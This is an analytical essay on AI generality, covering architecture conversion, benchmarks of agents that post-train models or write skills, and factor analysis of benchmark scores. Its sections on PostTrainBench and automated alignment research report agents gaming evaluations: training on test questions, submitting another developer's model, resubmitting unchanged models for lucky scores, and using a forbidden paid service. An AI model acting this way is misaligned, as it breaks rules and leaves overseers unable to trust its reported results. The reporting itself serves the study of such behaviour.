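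Searching for a better architecture also now takes less computation. *DASH* (2026) describes a search that takes minutes on one graphics processor. It reports that its hybrids, based on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, are better at retrieval than the released Jet-Nemotron models. *Super Apriel* (2026) keeps several kinds of layer in one trained model so its operators can choose a faster or slower arrangement later. In *JetViT* (2026), a search over an image model's layers recovered most of the performance lost in converting the model to linear attention. The original scored 68.74 on a test of labelling the parts of an image, a version with only linear attention scored 61.48, and the best combination of linear and local attention scored 66.43.

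In all these cases, a program chooses from options that people specified. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to what Drexler had in mind. Its system used language models to propose new linear-attention designs, write the code, run the tests and analyse the results. The system ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 hours of processor time, and the researchers counted 106 of the designs as better than the best earlier ones.

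Those tests used small models, with at most a few hundred million parameters, and picking winners from so many trials exaggerates their quality. Even if all 1,773 designs were equally good, the best would score more than three standard deviations above average by chance. Someone would have to retrain the winners several times at a larger scale to learn how many are real improvements. The 2026 conversions above use Gated DeltaNet and other layers that people designed, but this is only weak evidence against the automated designs, since engineers tend to choose layers that already have fast software.

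### Cheaper use or new abilities

Replacing attention has let models do what they could already do more efficiently, but none of these experiments shows that it adds new abilities. This is unsurprising because distillation trains the student to match the teacher, so a perfect student would have exactly the teacher's abilities. Raje and colleagues chose the original model as the teacher because they wanted to recover lost abilities rather than teach new ones. Goldstein and colleagues found that a student can also inherit a fault its new structure was meant to remove. They converted a model to a form of attention designed to stop it from concentrating attention on a few unimportant tokens, and the converted model performed well but still concentrated its attention in this way.

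Other changes of structure do add abilities. The byte models' better handling of characters and the diffusion models' ability to fill gaps are small examples. A clearer example is *Flamingo*, which Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022. They froze a language model, inserted new layers that let it use information from pictures, and trained those layers on images and video paired with text. The model could then answer questions about pictures after a few examples in its prompt, which the original could not do. This required both the new layers and a very large collection of pictures to learn from. As with robots, changing the structure gave the model a new kind of input or output, and training on new data taught the model to use it.

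Lower running costs can still widen the range of tasks worth giving to a general model. Chen, Thai and colleagues found that their converted 1.7-billion-parameter model could process a million tokens on hardware where the original ran out of memory. An insurer could use such a model on a whole archive of claims, provided the model can still find the relevant details. The insurer would gain much less when sorting short letters. That task is mostly reading, since the model writes only a category name, and Jet-Nemotron reads a 4,000-token prompt only 1.14 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B.

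Reducing a general model's running cost also weakens the financial case for a specialised one. In the earlier example, a specialised sorter saved one cent per letter and repaid its extra $48,000 after 4.8 million letters. With long documents, the general model might cost 1.2 cents per document and the specialised model 0.2 cents. If conversion cuts the general model's cost to 0.6 cents, the saving falls from one cent to 0.4 cents, and the specialised model takes 12 million documents to repay its extra cost.

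When generality means retargeting a model with little data, the more important question is whether a converted model learns new tasks as easily as the original. The best evidence is the comparison by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in which converted models gained nearly as much from the same further training as unconverted ones. But that training used many reasoning examples. A closer test would give both versions the insurer's 200 letters and compare how well each learns to sort them.

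## Tests of AI systems that build other AI services

For Drexler, general intelligence is the ability to build new services on request. Researchers can now test that ability directly by giving an AI agent a goal, computing power and sometimes data, then measuring how well the system it delivers performs. Such tests also help estimate the cost of adaptation when an agent does most of the work people used to do.

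### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do *post-training*, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pre-trained model into a useful one. The agent is given one of four small base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B) and a test on which to raise the model's score. It has ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor, and can use the web. It gets no training data, starter code or suggested settings.

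The seven tests cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), calling software functions (BFCL), creative writing (ArenaHard) and health advice (HealthBench). Each agent has 28 jobs, one for each combination of the four models and seven tests. An agent may score its model any number of times, but it may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model.

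In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to program. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a training program that used LoRA, and added a filter to remove copies of the test problems. Its first attempt used 203,000 examples, was far too slow and wasted almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, repaired a missing configuration file and scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model use, plus up to $28 to rent the processor.

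That is a poor programming model, since the developers' own tuned versions of the four models averaged 71.5% on the same test. But making it cost less than $35 and took no human work beyond writing the instructions.

To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues give each a weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{tuned}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where $s_i^{\text{tuned}}$ is the average score of the developers' tuned models on test $i$ and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ that of the untrained ones. Tests on which professional tuning gains little therefore count for more. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the developers' versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had managed 9.9%.

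Much of that 15.7-point gain was easy to get, and in March most of the agents' work achieved little that a prompt could not. By the benchmark's weights, more than a third of the gain came from function calling, where the score rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. Another quarter came from the science test, where it rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, about the score expected from guessing. The base models had been failing to give answers in the required form. Putting a few examples in the prompt, with no training, raised their average to 18.1%. Excluding function calling, the examples did slightly better than the best agent's training, at 19.4% against 18.9%.

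Newer agents have done much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, which averages 4.5% before training.

| Test | Agent with GPT-5.6 Sol | Agent with Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| School arithmetic | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
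| Health advice | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

On this base model, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version. The best agent in March closed 36%, though that figure covers all four base models. Rank and colleagues had expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They expected further progress to be harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released models stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

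The agents also have different strengths, so a buyer could benefit from choosing a different agent for each task. Opus 4.8 got far better results than GPT-5.6 Sol when training a model to write, but far worse results when training one to program. Using the best of the five general-purpose agents in the comparison for each test would give an average of about 42%, close to the developer's 44.8%, though choosing the agents by their test scores inflates this average slightly.

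The developers' versions are an awkward standard. Expert teams spend thousands of processor hours on them, but they tune one model for conversation, code, safety and many languages at once, while an agent in PostTrainBench tunes a separate model for each test. That helps to explain how one agent got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling when Google's own tuned version scored 67%. If the insurer asked for a letter sorter and then a reply writer, it would get two models, with no reason to expect either to do the other's job. So the benchmark measures how well an agent can produce Drexler's small tiles from somebody else's foundation model, not whether it could produce the foundation model or even a good general assistant.

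The agents in the March study all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models added reinforcement learning. Many agents stopped after two or three hours. Several groups have since tried to get better results from the same models by organising their work, for instance by keeping a shared record of which datasets an agent has tried. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes these attempts, but instead generates many post-training tasks and trains the agent itself on them. If this works, developers can train agents to get better at building services.

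### Agents that train on the test

An agent that can run a test repeatedly can easily raise its score by training on the questions. Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect the code and data from each run, and they gave any run it flagged the untrained model's score. In an audit of a later group of agents, the language model raised 23 flags across five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, had 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

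Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 science questions ten times in its training data. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems and changed the function names. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the developer's tuned version instead.

Other cases look more like carelessness. The function-calling questions are in a public dataset under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them with three of the four base models. The same agent produced the 89% that beat Google's version of Gemma, a result that deserves some caution even though the inspection presumably cleared that run. In another run, this agent noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. At around seven hours, after many failed attempts, it did so anyway. The rule had probably dropped out of its context by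 then.

An insurer that hires an agent to build a sorter therefore needs to keep some labelled letters where the agent can't reach them. If it has only 200 and holds back 40, the agent has 160 left for training. If the sorter then gets 90% of the 40 right, the margin of error is about nine points either way, which is too wide to tell a good sorter from a mediocre one. Learning from little data is much less useful to a buyer who needs a lot of data to check the result.

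### Contests with the data supplied

MLE-bench tests a smaller part of the job. It consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a given dataset. Agents receive the data and the scoring rule, and the benchmark compares their results with the human leaderboards. According to Rank and colleagues, a 2025 system with elaborate supporting software reached medal level in up to 47% of the competitions. Today's agents probably do better.

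Once the insurer has labelled its letters and decided how to score a sorter, its problem is much like a Kaggle competition. But Kaggle competitions are public and people often publish their solutions, so an agent's model may have learned some of the answers in pre-training.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many other tests of this kind. In MLS-Bench, one of the newer ones, agents must improve the methods inside an existing machine-learning system, and the benchmark compares their improvements with those of human experts. This requires more invention than a Kaggle competition, but the agent can change only a small part of the code, and people have already decided what counts as an improvement.

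### Ten faults and two research questions

Two studies of automated research, both from the summer of 2026, seem to point in opposite directions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception, invented facts and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results on a forum. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so nearly all their methods built training data from the small model's own output and simple rules.

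People had chosen three to five tests for each fault. On each test $b$, a method's score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves,

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b},$$

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three tests gets 0.4. One that closes 90%, 30% and 0% has the same ordinary average but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting a single test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

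For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and nearly always reduced the fault in simulated conversations. The reductions were often partial. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with safety research experience, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent's model use cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

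This comparison heavily favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on other abilities, which suggests that it is very hard for anyone to devise a working method without testing it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison. A fairer test would let the people run experiments too.

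The agents needed little originality. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which was already prominent in the literature. Some agents also tried to cheat, though much less often than in PostTrainBench. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

In a further experiment, closer to real product development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some relevant training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score. Anthropic's full training also had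 to deal with many problems the audit doesn't cover.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a research question to answer instead of a score to raise. They took the central question from each of two research papers that were not yet public, and asked an agent to answer it in a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, the model for tables of data. The agent, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, further credit for processors and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

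The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents started with ideas much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the resulting failures as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They also had AI reviewers criticise their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the researchers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

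Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Six days is a short time for such a project, and many human researchers would fail to write a good paper in that time. But lack of resources can't be the main explanation, because both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

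Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain the difference in results. The most likely reason is the feedback. In the study of faults, people had already decided what was wrong, how to measure it and what damage to other abilities was acceptable. An agent learned within about an hour whether an idea had worked, and it could try many more. In the open-ended study, the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question and recognise when an approach was failing. It had no score showing that a small invented dataset was inadequate. The AI reviewers in effect pointed this out, but the agent had to work out what to do about it.

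The standard for success also differed. Chen and colleagues asked whether a method beat an untrained model, while Kirgis and colleagues asked whether a paper deserved a place at a top conference. So the results would probably still differ somewhat even if agents were equally good at both kinds of work. A cleaner experiment would give agents the same problem twice, once with a score to raise and once with only a description of what the client wants, and have the same experts judge both results.

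Most requests for a new service fall somewhere between the two. An agent asked to sort letters into a company's 12 existing categories can be scored on accuracy, but there is no ready-made score for getting mail to the right people faster. A good way to do that might be to merge four of the categories or stop sorting some letters. An agent that only maximises accuracy on the old labels would never find that solution.

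### Instructions that agents write for each other

An agent can also add a service by writing a *skill* instead of training a model. A skill is a set of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, that another agent loads into its prompt. A skill doesn't change the model's parameters, and people can read and correct it.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, produce skills from an agent's own record of success and failure. Their system runs the agent on a set of tasks and pairs each failure with the most similar success. If the successful attempt included a step that the failed one left out, such as checking a file before editing it, that step becomes a candidate for the skill. The system then runs the agent on a second set of tasks with and without the skill, and calculates

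$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{n_{\text{repaired}} - n_{\text{broken}}}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks, $n_{\text{repaired}}$ the number that only the agent with the skill solves, and $n_{\text{broken}}$ the number that only the agent without it solves. If a skill repairs 12 tasks out of 100 and breaks 5, the net gain is 7 points. Counting the broken tasks is important because instructions that help with hard cases can easily disturb easy ones. The system revises the skill over several rounds and keeps the version with the largest net gain.

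Ma and colleagues tested eight models on new tasks, and average accuracy rose for all of them, by 3.3 to 10.1 points. They also found that skills produced by one model could help other models. But a skill can also cause a model to fail tasks it used to solve, so a firm should repeat the comparison on its own tasks before adopting somebody else's skill.

This method needs tasks with a way to score them. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. Its agent gets only a description of the task and the environment to do it in. It searches the web for documentation and writes between one and four skills. A separate session of the model writes tests for them, based on facts it can look up, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the documented format of a program's output. The agent then has up to three rounds to improve the skills against these tests, while the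 real tests stay hidden until the end.

| Skill used on SkillsBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Written from the model's own knowledge | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Written and tested with help from the web | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Human reference | 44.5% | 44.8% |

SkillsBench covers 11 fields in which the quality of the instructions tends to limit performance. On average, the agents' skills came within three points of the human reference, a strong result for a method that has no access to correct answers. Results varied widely by field. With Opus 4.6, the agent's skills raised the score on health tasks from 24.8% to 69.6%, but they solved no manufacturing tasks, where the human reference scored 46.7%. Gains were much smaller on two other benchmarks, where the agents already did well. On ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, Opus 4.6 went from 87.1% to 90.0%.

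Yan and colleagues compared their method only with others that did not search the web for knowledge, so some of the improvement may come from looking things up, which an agent could do without writing a skill. Their system also prepares skills separately for each task, so the main results don't show how much a skill would help with the next task of the same type. Writing a skill reduces the work of adding later services only if it helps with those tasks too. Spending an hour on a skill for reading vehicle damage reports makes more sense if a thousand later agents can use it than if each needs its own.

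### Claims from inside the laboratories

AI companies also report that their models help with the companies' own research, but outsiders have little information with which to check these claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved the company's researchers several weeks. The 81-page document that OpenAI published about the models' abilities and risks does not mention this. The PostTrainBench scores make the claim believable, but it would be far more informative if OpenAI described which parts of the work the model did and how often people had to step in. Stepping in might mean spending five minutes correcting a misunderstanding, which would barely reduce the time saved, or three hours debugging on a six-hour task, which would halve it.

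A company could instead publish the share of its research that AI carries out, but that share can rise without people doing less. Suppose a team completes 100 pieces of work a month, and a model then adds 25 small experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. If each piece counts equally, the model's share is 20%, though the team still does its original 100. The extra experiments may be very valuable or barely worth running. To tell, outsiders would need to know what the work was and whether anyone used the results.

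### Choosing the goal and keeping the service running

A team that builds a service has to decide what the service should do, get data, train or program the service, check it, and keep it working. The tests cover these steps very unevenly.

| Test | Choosing the goal | Getting data | Building | Checking | Maintaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | People | Agent | Agent | Agent, with a test that people supply | Not covered |
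| MLE-bench | People | People | Agent | Agent, with a scoring rule that people supply | Not covered |
| Chen and colleagues | People | Agent | Agent | Separate program, with tests that people chose | Not covered |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People set the question, agent chooses hypotheses | Agent | Agent | Agent and AI reviewers, then human experts | Not covered |
| Ma and colleagues | People | Agent, from its attempts at supplied tasks | Agent | Agent, with a scoring rule that people supply | Not covered |
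| Yan and colleagues | People | Agent | Agent | Agent writes its own tests | Not covered |

Agents are strongest at building, the only step they do in every test, and they can often find or make the data. It is less clear how well they can check their work. In *OPENSKILL*, the tests that agents wrote for themselves covered 88.9% of what the hidden tests were meant to check. This is encouraging, but those tasks had definite right answers. In the open-ended study, agents had plenty of criticism of their work but used it poorly.

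None of the tests requires an agent to decide which service would be worth building, though such decisions are a large part of what a good employee or consultant does. This ability is hard to test because people disagree about which service is best and may not learn who was right until years later.

Maintenance should be much easier to test, so there is less excuse for leaving it out. The database exercise by Asawa and colleagues, in which the tables change names halfway through, comes close, but the agent adjusts its own behaviour rather than maintaining a separate service. A proper test could replay a year of the insurer's mail in an afternoon. In month four, the insurer buys another firm, and letters about that firm's policies begin to arrive. In month eight, the claims department changes how it closes cases, so the labels mean something slightly different from then on. The agent would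 have to notice each change, ask for a few new labels and update the sorter without making it worse at the old categories. Its score would depend on accuracy over the whole year and the hours of staff time it used.

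## What benchmark scores show about generality

Few groups have tested agents that build services, but developers publish benchmark scores for nearly every model they release. People draw two conclusions about generality from these scores, and the evidence for each is quite different. The first is that if models that do well at mathematics also do well at law and chemistry, a single broad ability might lie behind all three. The second is that a model that does well at something unlike anything in its training can presumably learn other new tasks too.

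### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. He proposed that a single ability, called general intelligence or *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. His work led to *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few dimensions that account for most of the variation in a table of scores. Suppose four models take three tests.

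| Model | Reading | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The first step is to calculate how closely each pair of tests agrees. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that it is no help. Here reading has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, and mathematics and coding have a correlation of 0.4:

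$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The method then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that captures the most variation between models. The largest eigenvalue of $R$ is 2.35, and dividing it by the number of tests shows that this sum accounts for 78% of the variation. Its weights are 0.64 for reading and 0.54 for each of the others. Because all the weights are positive, researchers call the sum a *general factor*. This factor ranks the models A, B, C, D from worst to best. Strictly, the method is principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis and is used in many studies of AI models.

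A second component, the coding score minus the mathematics score, accounts for another 20% of the variation in scores. Model C is far better at coding than at mathematics, while B and D are better at mathematics. A buyer who looked only at the general factor would choose C over B, even though C is worse at mathematics.

### Were the best game players the most general?

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, used this approach on a 2015 competition meant to encourage generality, in which 23 programs played 49 video games they had not seen before. He treated each game's five levels as separate tasks, for a total of 245.

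The average correlation between two tasks was 0.106, and about 42% of the pairs had no positive correlation. A single factor accounted for 22% of the variation. Different programs won at different games, and the best ones were not clearly more general than the rest. Hernández-Orallo concluded that the programs weren't really general-purpose players. The sample is small, but it illustrates how a high average can come from excelling at some tasks and failing at others.

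He defines a general system as one that has similar success across a wide range of tasks. By this definition, a program that fails at everything is as general as one that succeeds at everything, so generality is worth having only together with ability.

His other experiment shows how easily a false general factor can appear. He generated 400 short random programs that moved along a row of cells containing 0s and 1s. The cells changed according to a fixed rule, and each of the 256 possible rules was a task. A program earned points when the cells around it contained 1s. The average correlation between tasks was 0.125, slightly higher than in the video games. But any program that kept writing 1s would do fairly well under most rules. When he rewarded 0s instead in half the tasks and gave the programs access to their rewards, the correlation fell to 0.004.

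Benchmarks for language models can have a similar weakness, because many require a short answer in a particular form. A model that learns to format its answers properly will improve on all of these at once, as happened in several of the training experiments.

Spearman had also found that scores on different tests are less closely related among more able people. Hernández-Orallo saw no such pattern in his programs. When he gave harder tasks to better programs, he saw a slight sign of the opposite, so he suggested that AI systems might become more general as they become more able. He called for more experiments, and language models have since provided a much larger population to study.

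### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has collected benchmark scores for many language models. Its *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks, and the figure is nearly as high for benchmarks from different fields as for those from the same field. The median is far above the 0.106 for the game players, partly because the language models were released years apart. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order.

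The high correlations led Epoch AI to combine the benchmarks into a single number for each model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. If model $m$ has capability $C_m$, and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

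On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73%, and a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, they should score 27% and 5%. Fitting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. This matters because models improve quickly, and a test that separated them well one year may be too easy the next.

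Epoch AI set the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score, and a highly specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its own field. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. A rise from 130 to 140 may not represent the same increase in ability as a rise from 150 to 160.

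Epoch AI reports that the index predicts the separate benchmark scores very well, which is evidence of a single ability. The index alone would not be evidence, since a formula with one capability per model always produces one number per model.

### What remains after the general factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions by applying principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The first component has positive weights on all the main benchmarks and accounts for about half the variation. The second is barely larger than random data would produce. It has high weights on simulated office work, operating a computer and a factory-building game, and negative weights on understanding video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics problems. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all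 versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

The negative weights mean that Claude models did worse at mathematics than would be expected from their general level, not that they were bad at it. If the first component has only positive weights, the second must have some negative ones, because the method makes the two components independent.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a much stronger general factor in a smaller sample. For 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks, the factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of human tests. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which inflates this figure. When he subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the figure fell to 77%. He also cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, where the figure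 was around 66%. They thought the results justified speaking of achievement rather than intelligence.

Krakauer then removed the general factor and looked at the leftovers. Seven of the ten correlations between pairs of tests were now negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the average is close to what the arithmetic forces. Once each model's general level is removed, its leftovers on the five tests must roughly cancel out, so a model that is above its own level on some tests has to be below it on others. With $K$ tests of equal weight and equal leftover variation, the average correlation must be

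$$-\frac{1}{K-1},$$

which is −0.25 for five tests. It would be about the same if the models had no real specialisms at all.

The leftovers for competition mathematics correlated with those for graduate-level science (+0.59), and the leftovers for school arithmetic correlated with those for programming (+0.53) but negatively with those for graduate-level science (−0.80). This suggests that some models were relatively good at hard reasoning and others at carrying out familiar procedures reliably, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

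The decline in Krakauer's title is in the general factor, which accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among those released after September 2024. However, the later group contains only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically produce a first component of about that size. Krakauer says that the sample is too small to confirm a change.

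The number of factors also depends on which tests and models researchers include. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one.

Calculating the index separately for each field makes uneven profiles easier to see. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been above their general index in software and below it in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be narrowing, since it was no more than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

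These comparisons between models can't reveal weaknesses that all models share, so researchers also need a human standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a proposal by 33 authors to define artificial general intelligence using a theory of human cognitive abilities. When they tested models, the models were strong where much knowledge was available but critically weak at storing long-term memories. An average over ordinary benchmarks would hide this weakness, because most benchmarks consist of separate questions and never require a model to remember information from a week earlier.

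### A common factor without a common ability

If ten companies each sold a bundle of five programs that shared nothing, for reading, mathematics, coding, law and chemistry, and richer companies spent more on all five, the richer companies' bundles would do better at everything. A general factor would appear in the scores, even though no program had become better at law because another had learned chemistry.

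If a company's budget accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variation on each test, and the rest is unrelated, any two tests will have a correlation of $\rho$. The first component then accounts for

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}$$

of the variation across $K$ tests. For five tests and $\rho$ = 0.7, that is 76%, almost the same as the 77% that Krakauer found after removing the trend over time. The match doesn't show that language models are bundles of this kind, and in one respect they clearly aren't, because they use the same parameters for many tasks. But it does show that a large general factor is compatible with no transfer at all.

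Several of the same causes apply to language models. Larger models are usually also trained on more data and with more computation. Customers want one model that writes, programs and does mathematics, so developers prepare it for many tests at once. A general factor also measures only differences between models. If every model had the same broad ability, their scores would differ only by chance and no general factor would appear, however general each model was.

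Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, while in a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately and choose to work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Claude's scores are weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in software did not make its models equally strong at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence, though the spending would also make sense if that data improved other abilities.

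A developer can build a very broad model even if training in one area does little to improve performance in others, but must then train the model for each area separately. The training experiments test for transfer between areas more directly than benchmark scores do, and they found some, mostly in how reliably models used abilities they already had.

Epoch AI also suggests trying models on an unusual benchmark that was not in their training data, to see whether the scores follow the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model. One approach is to use tasks that people find easy and models find hard. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* treats such tasks as a reason to replace the single scale with four skills, since a benchmark can't have one difficulty if it is trivial for people and very hard for machines. The best-known tests of this kind come from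 François Chollet.

### Efficiency in learning something new

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his formula can be simplified to

$$\text{intelligence} \propto \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

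*Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts the task. *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the tested situations differ from those it learned from. If the insurer's new letters are nearly identical to the 200 labelled ones, the difficulty is close to zero and even a perfect score is little evidence of generality. The full definition averages over a range of tasks and over different ways of learning each one.

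Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 at sorting the letters, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and an experience of 0.1. The first started with most of the knowledge it needed, so its priors are 0.8, while the second's are 0.2. The first scores (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.5 and the second scores (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.2 + 0.1) = 1.5. By this measure the second system is three times as intelligent, although both sort the letters equally well.

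Aguilera Briones notes that performance, learning efficiency and a human-style profile of abilities are different quantities, so a system can count as generally intelligent by one standard but not by another. Chollet's standard, learning efficiency, is the closest of the three to generality in the sense of how easily a new task can be added. Nobody can calculate the priors of a large language model, because that would require working out how much of its training was relevant to the task. Chollet instead designed tests that try to keep priors and experience small for everyone.

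### From coloured grids to unexplained games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first of these tests, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in each enclosed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require few priors, only very basic knowledge of things like objects and counting. The few examples provide little experience, and each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one shouldn't reveal the rule for the next. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format but is harder.

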